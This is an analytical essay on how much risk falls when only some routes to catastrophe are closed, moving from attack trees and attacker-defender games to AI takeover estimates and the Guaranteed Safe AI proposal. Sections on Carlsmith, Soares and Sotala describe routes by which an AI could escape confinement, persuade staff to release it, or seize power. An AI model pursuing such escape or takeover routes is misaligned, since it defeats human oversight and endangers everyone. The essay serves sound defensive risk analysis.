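# How much risk falls when only some routes to catastrophe are closed

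## How risk adds up when there are several routes

Partial coverage is protection that closes some of the routes by which an adversary could cause a catastrophe and leaves others open. It is a familiar problem in security engineering, counter-terrorism and military planning. It also arises in the debate on advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where some researchers propose to prove mathematically that critical software and hardware behave as intended. Such proofs might close some routes but would leave others open, and an adversary needs only one that works. The question is how much safer a society becomes when only some routes are closed.

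Besides the number of routes closed, the drop in risk depends on how many routes the adversary will try, how hard it is to switch between them, whether they share any step, and how far we can trust the closures.

A route is one complete way of bringing about the catastrophe. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a written specification, for instance that no input can make a program write outside its own memory. If a route runs through a verified system, the proof can close it, which is called verified hardening. But the model may differ from the actual machine, or the engineers may have specified something other than what they needed. Residual risk is the chance that a route counted as closed still works for reasons like these.

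### Trees of AND and OR

Safety engineers use fault trees to show how a plant or aircraft can fail, with the unwanted event at the top and the faults that could cause it branching below. Security specialists diagram deliberate attacks in much the same way. According to the survey *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023), Weiss first proposed the attack diagrams as "threat logic trees", and Schneier, Salter and Moore popularized them as attack trees.

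*Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) gives a small example in which a thief wants a PIN code. The thief can steal a notebook that contains the code or carry out a cryptographic attack, which takes two steps, intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption. In the attack tree, an OR gate joins the notebook theft to the cryptographic attack because either is enough, and an AND gate joins the two cryptographic steps because the thief needs both. The tree therefore has two minimal attacks, meaning sets of steps that succeed together but fail if any one step is removed. Each minimal attack corresponds exactly to a route.

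The gates correspond to two ways of modelling a catastrophe. In a conjunctive model, the catastrophe requires every one of several steps, so it is at most as likely as the least likely step. In a disjunctive model, any one of several routes is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as likely as the likeliest route. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that real disasters mix the two. There are several routes to catastrophe, and each requires several steps. Preventing one step is enough to close a route, but this may reduce the risk of catastrophe very little if other routes remain open.

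### Trying everything, or only the best

Take four independent routes, A, B, C and D, which succeed with probability 0.10, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. If someone tries them all, the catastrophe stays away only if all four fail. The total risk is

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98) = 18.7%.

For any number of independent routes, the union formula gives the total risk as 1 minus the product of the chances that each route does not lead to catastrophe. Closing A removes the factor 0.90 and leaves a risk of 9.7%, while closing B instead leaves 14.4%. Closing one of the four routes can therefore cut the risk by about half, but only because A accounted for about half of it.

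Under this formula, closing one route lowers the total risk by that route's probability multiplied by the chance that none of the other open routes leads to catastrophe. For A, the reduction is 0.10 × 0.903, or 9.0 percentage points. As long as all the probabilities are small, the multiplier stays near 1, so closing several routes lowers the total by nearly the sum of their separate reductions.

An adversary with only one attempt picks the route most likely to succeed, so the risk is the largest of the four probabilities, 10%. Closing A lowers the risk to 5%, because B is then the best route. Closing only B leaves it at 10%, because the adversary would have chosen A anyway.

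Attack-tree analysts compute the same figure and call it the probability of the most likely attack. In an example from Budde and Stoelinga, stealing a notebook works with probability 0.07, while the cryptographic route needs two steps with probabilities 0.95 and 0.01, so it works with probability 0.0095. The most likely attack therefore has a 7% chance of success, and locking up the notebook would cut that to just under 1%. A thief who tried both routes independently would succeed 7.9% of the time. When one route is far more likely to work than the rest, the two calculations give similar results, and closing that route removes most of the risk.

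### Why the last closures count most

Partial coverage works well in these examples because each route is unlikely to succeed. If an adversary has ten independent routes, each with a 50% chance of success, the union formula gives a 99.9% chance that at least one succeeds. Closing five routes lowers that chance only to 96.9%, and closing nine lowers it to 50%.

Total risk levels off near 100% when many routes are open, so the first of those closures lowers it by only a tenth of a percentage point. Each later closure lowers it by twice as much as the one before. The ninth lowers it by 25 points, and a tenth would remove the remaining 50. This follows from the multiplier described above: with nine other even-odds routes open, closing the remaining route makes a difference only if all nine fail, and the chance of that is 1 in 512.

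A defender who closes routes one at a time and runs out of money partway may therefore have reduced the risk very little. An auditor who reviewed the programme at the halfway point would probably recommend cancelling it, even if finishing it were worth the full cost. The pattern is even more extreme against an adversary who tries only the best route, because the risk stays at 50% until the defender closes the tenth route.

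### What the switch costs

Both calculations so far leave out the money, skill and time needed to use a route, which vary from one route to another. Suppose that A takes 10 units of these resources, B 12, C 40 and D 100, and that would-be attackers' resources are spread evenly from 0 to 100 units. The 90% of attackers with at least 10 units can then use at least one route. Closing A lowers that share to 88%, and closing both A and B lowers it to 60%.

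Substitution is an attacker's move from a closed route to an open one, and the substitution cost is the extra money, skill, time or chance of failure that the move brings. The substitution cost from A to B is 2 units, so closing A alone stops almost nobody. Going on from B to C adds 28 units, which is too much for more than a quarter of all the attackers.

| Routes closed | Risk if the adversary tries all open routes | Risk if the adversary tries only the best | Share of adversaries who can afford a route |
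|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 10% | 90% |
| A | 9.7% | 5% | 88% |
| B | 14.4% | 10% | 90% |
| A and B | 4.9% | 3% | 60% |
| A, B and C | 2.0% | 2% | 0% |

Closing A looks very effective in the two risk columns but a waste of money in the budget column. Whether it was worth doing depends on whether adversaries are held back by low odds of success or by a lack of money. Time can replace money in this example. A slower route delays the adversary, which is useful if the defender can notice and respond.

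### Cutting links in a network

Operations researchers study a more general version of the budget example, called network interdiction. They draw the adversary's options as a network of links, each with a length that represents cost, time or danger. The adversary takes the shortest path from start to goal. The opposing side spends a limited budget on removing or lengthening links to make the shortest path as long as possible. Israeli and Wood (2002), in *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction*, formulated this as an optimisation problem and developed faster ways of solving it. *On Greedy and Strategic Evaders in Sequential Interdiction Settings with Incomplete Information* (2018) gives the standard example of a smuggler choosing from a finite set of routes. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method quickly finds the best links to remove or lengthen in every large network.

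*Supermodularity and Submodularity in Network Interdiction* (Zhou, Jiang and Shen, 2026) gives a test for when one cut raises the value of another. (The paper calls the side that cuts links the attacker, the reverse of the usage here.) The test depends on which way the links that this side can lengthen point around each closed loop in the network. If every two such links on the same loop point in opposite directions around it, a given cut never gains less after other cuts than it would have gained before them. If every two point the same way, a given cut never gains more. Links on parallel routes point in opposite directions, because a loop made of two parallel routes runs forward along one and backward along the other. Links in series on a single route point the same way.

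The four routes illustrate the parallel case. Closing B alone doesn't change the adversary's easiest option, which is still A at 10 units. Once A is closed, closing B raises the minimum needed from 12 units to 40. In the series case, A consists of two steps that take 4 and 6 units, and a defence can add 5 units to either step. One such defence raises A to 15, so the adversary switches to B at 12 and the defender gains 2 units. Adding a defence to the other step of A gains nothing, because the adversary is already using B.

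In verified hardening, it is natural for engineers who have proved one component correct to move on to the next component of the same system, since they already have the tools and staff. But if both components lie on the same route to catastrophe, the second proof mostly protects against a mistake in the first. The engineers might reduce risk more by hardening an unrelated system that nobody on the team understands.

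### Steps that several routes share

All of this changes when every route, or most routes, must pass through the same step. Budde and Stoelinga give the example of a pickpocket, who may succeed through quick fingers or because a traffic accident happens at the right moment, but has to walk next to the victim either way.

Suppose that A, B, C and D all begin with obtaining the same material, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and that the remaining steps succeed with probability 0.20, 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04. Each route taken singly keeps its old overall probability. The total risk is

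0.5 × [1 − (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.94 × 0.96)] = 17.5%.

Halving the chance of obtaining the material, from 0.5 to 0.25, halves the total risk to 8.8%. This holds for any number of routes, because the chance of completing the shared step multiplies the combined chance that at least one continuation succeeds. Saturation affects only that combined chance. If ten continuations with even odds replace the four, the risk starts at just under 50%. Closing five of them lowers it to 48.4%, while halving the chance of the shared step lowers it to 25%.

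The advantage lasts only as long as every route depends on the step. If even one route with a 50% chance of leading to catastrophe doesn't need the material, the risk cannot fall below 50%, even when the defenders make the material impossible to get.

When the branches of a tree share no steps, an analyst can work from the bottom up, combining the numbers at each gate. Budde and Stoelinga stress that this procedure no longer works once branches share a step. In the example above, treating the four routes as independent would give 18.7% again, because it ignores that all four depend on the same first step.

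### Correlated routes and imperfect closures

Correlation causes the gap between 18.7% and 17.5%, and the gap could be much wider. If B works only in circumstances where A also works, C only where B does, and D only where C does, the total risk is 10%, the probability of A, and closing B, C and D together doesn't reduce it. If no two routes could succeed in the same circumstances, the total would be the sum of their probabilities, 20%, and closing any route would reduce the total by that route's full probability. The true figure lies between 10% and 20%. For the ten even-odds routes, the range is 50% to 100%.

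The adversary is a common source of correlation between routes. Someone with the skill, money and patience to manage A is more likely than most people to manage B as well, so competence acts like a shared step. If the ten even-odds routes all depended only on competence, the risk would be 50% with all ten open and still 50% with nine closed. This kind of correlation lowers the initial risk, but it also makes closing only some of the routes less effective.

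Closed routes can still carry some risk. Suppose all ten routes have a proof, each proof has a 5% chance of resting on a wrong specification, and a route with a flawed proof still succeeds 50% of the time, as it would with no proof. Each closed route then carries a residual risk of 2.5%. If the flaws are independent, someone who tries all ten routes succeeds 22.4% of the time, even though every route is nominally closed. With nine routes closed and one open, the figure is 60.2%, compared with 50% if the closures were perfect. Flawed proofs add the most risk when all or nearly all the routes are closed, which is also when perfect closures would reduce risk the most, because total risk stays close to 100% while many routes are open.

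Flaws can also be correlated. If all ten proofs depend on one proof-checking tool, and that tool is the only thing that can be wrong, the risk is 5.0%. On average, this is lower than the risk from ten independent chances of error, but if the tool fails, all the routes that the proofs had closed reopen at once.

The risk also depends on whether the adversary can find the flaw. An adversary who has one attempt and can't tell a sound proof from an unsound one has a 2.5% chance of success. The chance that at least one of the ten proofs is unsound is 40.1%, so an adversary who can spot an unsound proof before choosing succeeds 20.1% of the time, about eight times as often.

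### Whether attackers spread or concentrate

So far we have assumed that the adversary tries either one route or all of them. In attacker-defender games, which economists use to model such conflicts, that behavior follows from the two sides' interests.

*Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) models a defender who must hold every front against an attacker who needs to win only one. Even if the defender has an advantage on each front, its payoff falls to zero when there are many fronts, and with some probability it surrenders without making any effort. Each side's chance of winning a front equals its share of the total effort made there. For illustration, suppose the attacker puts 1 unit of effort into each of ten fronts and the defender puts in 4, though these are not the model's equilibrium levels. The attacker loses any given front 80% of the time but has an 89% chance of winning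 at least one.

In that game the attacker's best plan is to attack everywhere. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, removed luck, so that whoever commits more force to a target always wins it. When the defender loses everything by losing one target, their attacker strikes a single target at random. So how many routes a rational attacker tries depends on how much chance affects each attempt. Kovenock and Roberson also report an experiment they ran with Roman Sheremeta. Participants attacked a single target more than 80% of the time when greater force always won. When chance played a part, they still attacked a single target almost 45% of the time, and attacked every target, as theory recommends, less than 30% of the time. Results from laboratory volunteers are weak evidence of how terrorists would behave, but they suggest that people concentrate their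 attacks more than they should.

In both games, the two sides move at once. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2007) analyses a model in which the attacker sees the defences before choosing a target. More protection at one location then makes an attack on the others more likely, and the defender sometimes does best to leave a location undefended to influence where the attacker strikes. An adversary facing verified software with a published proof is in the same position, since anyone can read which routes are no longer worth trying. All three games end after a single exchange, whereas fraudsters and banks, for example, respond to each other for years.

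An attacker may also decide not to attack. *Blue versus Red*, by Fultz and Grossklags, models attacks that each carry some chance that the authorities catch and fine the attacker, whether or not the attack succeeds. If the expected fine exceeds the most the attacker could gain, there is no attack, regardless of the defences. The chance of capture grows with the number of attempts, following the union formula. If each attempt carries a 20% chance of capture, trying all four routes instead of A alone raises the chance of success from 10% to 18.7% and the chance of capture from 20% to 59%. An attacker with something to lose will therefore usually try only one route.

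### Accidents, people and highly capable AI

No one chooses which accident happens, so closing one route to disaster does not make another more likely. A pipe, for example, corrodes at the same rate whatever the engineers do about the valves. The union formula therefore applies, with an allowance for common causes such as a flood that disables several safeguards together. In a well-run plant each route's probability is small, so closing several routes reduces risk by nearly the sum of what closing each one alone would. Closing only some routes is sound practice there, but a good record against accidents is weak evidence of how well it will work against someone who looks for the routes left open.

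The best-route and budget calculations suit human adversaries with limited means, because such people can make few attempts, have the skills for only some routes, and in many cases fear capture. The benefit of closing a route then depends mainly on the gap between that route and the next-best one. When there are many adversaries, however, the union formula applies again. Twenty independent attackers who each try only A have an 87.8% chance of causing the catastrophe. If A is closed and each of them tries B instead, every attacker's chance of success is halved, but the total probability falls by only about a quarter, to 64.2%.

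A highly capable AI, meaning one that outdoes human experts at planning, deception and breaking into computers, might have a high chance of success on any open route. If so, closing some routes would barely reduce the total risk while others stayed open. The AI might also make many attempts in parallel. Partial coverage relies on switching routes being difficult, but switching could be easy for an AI that isn't stopped by the budgets that stop most people. It would also find weaknesses that less expert attackers miss, and it might discover routes nobody has listed, which calculations over known routes leave out.

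However, if the AI expects its operators to shut it down after one failed attempt, it effectively has only one try, so the best-route calculation still applies. And if all routes share a step, the total risk is multiplied by the chance of completing that step, so making it harder would reduce the total risk proportionally, however capable the AI is. This requires a step that the AI can neither perform easily nor avoid. People judge whether a step qualifies from a list of routes, and the list for this kind of AI is the most likely to be incomplete.

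## Estimates of AI takeover: a chain of steps or a list of routes

Estimates of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend, range from a few percent to near certainty. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, multiplied the probabilities of six things that must all happen for AI systems to take over, and got about 5%. Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, listed things that must all go right for humanity to survive, and put the risk above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human mental work.) In Carlsmith's model, blocking any one of the six steps is enough to prevent takeover, but in Soares's, a defence that closes only some routes leaves others that are each enough for catastrophe.

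### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or hacking, and that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. He asks how likely such systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces what humanity's future could be worth. The probability he gives each premise assumes that all the earlier ones are true.

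| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
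| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 65% for feasibility comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress. He puts incentives at 80% because planning seems useful for many tasks, though he allows that collections of specialised systems might do the same work without planning. He is less sure how difficult it is to build safe systems. He expects it to be very hard to build a system that would not seek power under any circumstances, but a system in use only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and ordinary testing should reveal many problems.

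Carlsmith gives the trillion-dollar premise 65% even though he expects "warning shots", early misbehaviour by weaker systems that people notice and correct. He doubts that everyone would respond well enough, because caution varies so much between developers. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. He considers that far short of the disempowerment of humanity, so he gives that further step 40%.

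Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which one of the premises doesn't hold. He also tried low and high values for all the premises, which gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and he admits that his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, but gave no new figures for the individual premises. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would be enough, since that brings the product to 12%.

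### Where hardening enters the chain

Verified hardening acts mainly on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the disempowerment of humanity, because at that step AI systems have to beat people who are trying to stop them. If hardening cut the probability of that step from 40% to 20%, the overall probability would fall from 5.1% to 2.6%. Hardening has little effect on the first three premises, which concern what people can build and want to build.

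However, there are several routes through this step. Carlsmith discusses eleven mechanisms that affect whether a bid for power succeeds, including hacking, secrecy, money, computing power, human labour, political influence and weapons. An AI that hacks easily would find it easier to steal money, obtain computers and take control of automated factories, so hacking is partly a step that these routes share. But the same AI might rent the computers and pay people to work for it. Carlsmith notes that the AI's main route to power could even be peaceful, through selling valuable goods and services, which proofs about software would not prevent.

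If the 40% comes from four independent routes with equal chances, each has a 12% chance of success. Closing two of them lowers the step to 22.5% and the total from 5.1% to 2.9%, nearly halving it. But if all four routes work in exactly the same circumstances, when the AI is very capable and governments are slow to react, closing two leaves the step at 40% and the total at 5.1%.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, but Carlsmith's reasons suggest that the routes are substantially correlated. His doubt is largely about whether the world "gets its act together" after the damage, and a disorganised world would be vulnerable to every route. If so, closing half the routes would reduce the probability of this step by well under half.

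Hardening might also make the trillion dollars of damage less likely, since break-ins are one way to cause it. But a higher probability at a later step would offset part of that gain. If hardened systems stop the weaker AIs, the AIs that still do that much damage will tend to be the most dangerous, so the chance that they go on to disempower humanity will be higher than 40%.

### Soares's conditions for survival

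Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group known for its pessimism about AI. He thinks survival requires an unlikely run of events, and he sorts what has to go right into three groups. He wrote his post because people kept assuming he thought catastrophe required such a run.

The state of the world must make it possible to prevent disaster. There must be some way to do this with early AGI, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation must also have time to build the system carefully, which probably means that it has no close rivals or that all its rivals are cautious. Governments must not obstruct the work.

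Researchers must solve the technical problem of alignment, getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, well enough for good people to use the AI safely. They have to see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work before there is an AGI to study.

Finally, the organisation's team must care about alignment in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and notice danger signs. The organisation must also avoid splitting up or leaking the technology. Soares lists about fifteen conditions altogether and calls the list incomplete. Like Carlsmith's, it covers only misalignment and leaves out deliberate misuse.

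The conditions do not include stopping a misaligned AI once it is loose, though one could read this into the requirement for a strategy that prevents disaster. The commenter titotal objected that Soares had put the chance of an early rogue AI defeating humanity near 100% without stating it as a premise. Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is easy to surpass. He argued that evolution did not select people for scientific ability, and that the program AlphaGo Zero overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about the board game Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself.

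Bensinger acknowledged that the Go result doesn't prove human ability is as easy to beat in science that depends on physical data, but he called it a strong hint. It is a weaker hint about takeover. A program can play Go against itself any number of times under fixed rules, whereas an AI trying to take over would face people who respond to what it does and could shut it down after a failed attempt. Carlsmith also notes that new technology can require laboratories, workers and slow experiments, however clever the AI is.

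Stating the missing premise shows where hardening can reduce the risk. For example, suppose there is a 95% chance that someone deploys a misaligned AGI. If it always wins, the risk is 95%, but if defences limit its chance of winning to 70%, the risk is 66.5%. That is a large reduction, but this premise explains only a small part of the disagreement between the two men. If Carlsmith raised his figure for disempowerment from 40% to 100%, his total would still be only 12.8%. Most of the gap comes from how likely they think people are to build and deploy dangerous systems, and hardening has little effect on that likelihood.

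### Too many stages, in either direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, gave the name "multiple-stage fallacy" to a common way of making an event look improbable. A forecaster splits the event into many stages, gives each a probability that is somewhat too low, and multiplies. If ten stages are all certain to happen but the forecaster, reluctant to go higher, gives each 90%, the product is 35%. With twenty stages, it is 12%.

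Carlsmith gives three reasons for this danger. People find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they treat the premises as less correlated than they are. They are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the overall estimate. And the conclusion may be true even if some of the premises are false.

His own estimate holds up fairly well against the first reason. He says the trillion-dollar premise becomes much more likely if one assumes strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. To test whether the number of premises mattered, he reworked the argument into three, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he thought this check showed little, because he had spent a long time thinking in six premises and had deliberately made the figures consistent. In response to the third reason, he concedes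 that the product is a lower bound, because AI systems could take over without every premise being true. The estimate later rose to more than 10%, which is the direction the fallacy would predict, but the rise could just as well reflect news about AI.

The opposite error is to multiply the probabilities of the conditions for success. By the union formula, the risk is 1 minus that product, so a long list of conditions makes catastrophe look nearly certain, just as a long list of stages makes it look remote. If each of Soares's three groups has a 46% chance of going right and the groups are independent, the chance of survival is just under 10%, which is enough for his headline figure. If the groups all go right or wrong together, it is 46%. With fifteen conditions at 80% each, the chance of survival ranges from 3.5% if they are independent to 80% if they are all met or missed together.

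Soares raises the objection himself and calls it the "dual fallacy". He admits that the conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is. A civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate probabilities. He adds that his estimate of survival could never fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's future competence, however many conditions were added. Some conditions can also replace others, since a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

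These admissions clear him of the error, but they also mean that the list adds little support to his 90% estimate. The estimate depends on a judgement that humanity is incompetent and will stay so, and his main evidence is the United States government's early handling of Covid-19. Carlsmith, by contrast, notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950 and that people have largely refrained from cloning humans. Both men chose only a handful of cases, which are weak evidence for a figure as high as 90%.

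Another problem Carlsmith mentions is that compressing an argument into few premises can hide steps that all have to happen. Soares's argument is more exposed to this problem. It assumes that a rogue AI would win, and someone who thinks about risk through Soares's list could easily forget that this assumption needs defending.

### Sotala's list of alternatives

Carlsmith and Soares each give one overall structure and an estimate of the risk. Kaj Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* summarises his book chapter, which instead lists alternative routes to catastrophe. He worries that the usual story, in which an AI becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world, draws fair criticism for its many specific details and distracts people from other ways things could go wrong.

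An AI might gain capability by improving itself rapidly, or a group of AIs might do so together. It might excel in only one dangerous field, such as biological warfare, cyberwarfare or manipulating people, or it might gradually take over work from humans. It could gain autonomy by exploiting a technical weakness or by persuading someone to let it out. Its owners could also release it for profit, for a criminal purpose, out of ethical conviction, in desperation, or because they trust it. It might also stay confined but control decisions in practice, if nobody dares to overrule its advice.

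Sotala also distinguishes two levels of strategic advantage. A decisive advantage, a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is enough for complete world domination. A major advantage is enough to threaten a catastrophe, which he defines as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths. An AI may act before it has a decisive advantage. If several AIs are competing, one might try a takeover with poor odds because it expects that a rival would otherwise move first and make its odds worse.

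The list mixes AND and OR, since an AI needs both capability and autonomy but has several ways to get each. Sotala's summary table has nine entries for each, counting one capability entry labelled "something else", which makes 81 combinations. Software with no exploitable flaws would prevent escape through a technical weakness, and if it also made cyberwarfare impossible, 64 combinations would remain. The entries are not equally likely, and some combinations make little sense, so one can't turn this count into a probability. It does show that verified software would leave most combinations open, including those in which a company releases its AI to keep up with a competitor.

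Hardening also helps more in some of Sotala's scenarios than in others. It could help a lot against an AI that moves early with modest abilities, because such an AI may have only one skill to rely on. It would help much less against an AI that runs a powerful company through its advice, since the staff who carry out the advice already have the passwords.

Long lists of routes bring back the problem of too many entries. Someone who considers twenty independent routes and is unwilling to put any below 2% will arrive at a total risk of at least 33%. Sotala avoids this mistake because he gives no probabilities, but he also gives no way to tell which routes account for most of the risk.

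### Harms that interact

In all the models so far, AI systems take control at a particular moment. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis. She also proposes an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller harms from many AI systems could interact and weaken society over the years until an ordinary shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

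Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has wrecked public debate, criminals break into household devices at will, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of jobs. None of this is fatal alone. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

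In this model, removing one contributor can help even if the others continue. Kasirzadeh doesn't quantify this, but a simple example shows why. Suppose five harms each put 1 unit of strain on society, and each pair adds another 0.5 because the two make each other worse, for a total of 10 units. Removing one harm also removes its four interactions, so removing a fifth of the harms cuts the strain by 30%, to 7 units. If society collapses at 8 units, this prevents the collapse.

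Accumulated harm also has no single adversary who responds to a closed route by choosing another. Individual criminals may do so, but unemployment doesn't rise because someone has secured the power grid. In this respect, accumulated harm is more like an industrial accident than an attack. Hardening the grid would reduce everyday insecurity and remove one possible trigger for collapse, though other shocks could still trigger it in a fragile enough society. If the limit in the example were 6 units instead of 8, removing one harm would not prevent the collapse, but removing two would.

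Kasirzadeh's case rests on a thought experiment, and she responds to two objections to it. The first is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of Covid-19 showed. Her answer supports the claim that shocks spread quickly more than the claim that nobody could recover from them. The second objection is that such interactions are too complex to predict. She agrees that they are complex and calls for monitoring and simulation, which would be needed before anyone could say which contributor is most worth removing.

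### Models that combine AND and OR

Researchers have recently tried to supply the missing numbers, starting with threats narrower than takeover. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of people using AI for cyberattacks. Each model estimates the expected yearly loss in dollars by multiplying the number of attackers, the attacks each one attempts per year, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does.

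To estimate the chance of success, the models divide an attack into tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing passwords. The attacker needs every tactic in the model to work. Some tactics have several techniques, which the models join with AND or OR, as in an attack tree, or with CHOICE. Under CHOICE, any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one.

OR describes an attacker who tries every route, and CHOICE describes one who tries only the best. If two independent techniques for getting into a network work 30% and 20% of the time, closing the better one cuts the OR attacker's chance of getting in from 44% to 20% and the CHOICE attacker's from 30% to 20%. Because the chances of success at each tactic are multiplied together, the expected loss falls in the same proportion, provided the number of attacks and the damage from each stay the same.

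To account for correlation, Murray and colleagues ask experts for the chance that each tactic works given that the previous one worked. Avoiding the multiple-stage fallacy requires this kind of conditioning. They chose not to build full attack trees because real networks differ too much, data on particular networks are scarce, and experts would have to estimate too many numbers.

One of the nine models covers a ransomware gang that breaks into a small company through its public-facing software, then extorts money from it. The team wanted estimates of the model's ten risk factors at five levels of AI ability, or 50 estimates per expert. Each level was defined by the hardest task an AI could complete in a standard test of hacking skill. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about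 the chance that each step works, perhaps partly because a probability can't go above 100%.

The team also had a language model simulate experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' figures for how much AI increases the total risk in this scenario were in some cases more than ten times the language model's. The nine risk models mostly relied on the simulated experts, and the AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

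Each of these models covers a single scenario, which limits how well it can account for substitution. If better-protected software led the gang to switch from ransomware to phishing, the ransomware model would show a fall in losses, and the rise in phishing losses would appear only in a different model. The nine results therefore can't simply be read as the benefit of closing a route.

Takeover is harder to model than ransomware, which has a long record of cases. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper on the method, describes the whole field as "still in its infancy". *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, attributes part of the difficulty to the fact that the nuclear industry's methods assume engineers can identify in advance the ways a system might fail, which they can't do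 for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings. It also finds that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative and offers few ways to compare scenarios, which makes it hard to use for deciding which defences to fund. Carlsmith, for example, gives a 40% chance that AI systems succeed by some combination of his eleven mechanisms, but doesn't estimate how much of that depends on hacking.

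## Guaranteed safe AI: which routes the proposal would close

Guaranteed safe AI is a proposal to let a powerful AI act only after a mathematical check has found the action safe. David Dalrymple and others proposed it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), and Nora Ammann, a co-author, answers its critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. The proposal might close many of the routes to catastrophe that run through software and machinery that engineers can model, but fewer of those that run through people, who are much harder to model.

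### How the check works

The proposal has three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of the AI's surroundings, used to predict the effects of its outputs. A safety specification sets out what must not happen. A verifier uses the world model to check whether an output meets the specification. For example, suppose an AI that manages a power grid proposes to disconnect a line. The world model gives the loads that the other lines might then carry, and the specification forbids any load above a line's limit. The command takes effect only if the verifier can show that no line would exceed its limit.

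Nobody has to trust the AI or understand how it thinks. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, explains in a comment on Ammann's post that the AI has to supply a proof along with its solution. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is simple and takes little computation. A small program that people do trust can therefore act as a gatekeeper between the AI and the world.

The world model can be vague as long as it isn't wrong. Ammann's example is a model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees, which can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. The model has to allow for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for things that could not. As a result, the verifier will block some safe actions. The guarantee can also be a probability, for instance that a component has at most a 1% chance of overheating.

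A monitor compares the model's predictions with what actually happens and can hand control to a simpler, more cautious system if the model turns out to be wrong. In one such design, the verifier checks only a couple of steps ahead, to confirm that the cautious system could still recover from there, so it doesn't have to prove that the AI will keep things safe indefinitely.

### What the guarantees could protect

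Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had already proposed provably safe systems in 2023. Supporters' examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place or have a remote off switch. Ammann's list includes verified hardware and bug-free rewrites of existing software, as well as power grids, water supplies, transport and supply chains. She also hopes to combine DNA screening with automated production of antibodies.

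She thinks the method works best where the science is solid and small disturbances don't grow into large ones. She concedes that it doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what safe conversation is. It also doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, unless averages over large numbers of people are good enough.

DNA synthesis shows how much depends on the choice of specification. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds takes Tegmark and Omohundro to mean that a synthesizer must prove its product safe for humans, and says this would need about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that they meant something much simpler, in which a biosafety board would list permitted sequences and the machine would make only those. Ammann suggests checking every protein that a virus's genes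 code for against every protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pairing might let it enter a cell. She admits that her wider plan for biological defence is beyond present abilities, and that this test would block some useful gene therapies.

A permitted list is by far the easiest of these to enforce, but the proof can't show that the board chose well, and researchers would have to wait for approval of anything new. Ammann's test would miss diseases of crops and livestock.

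Among the main routes that people fear, proofs reach some much better than others:

| Route | Coverage | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into critical systems through software bugs | Covered | Wrong specifications, and unverified layers such as the chips underneath |
| Harmful commands from an AI that runs a grid or a supply chain | Covered where operators install a gatekeeper | Errors in the world model |
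| Theft of an AI model, or its escape from a laboratory | Partly covered | Insiders, deceived staff, and models already in circulation |
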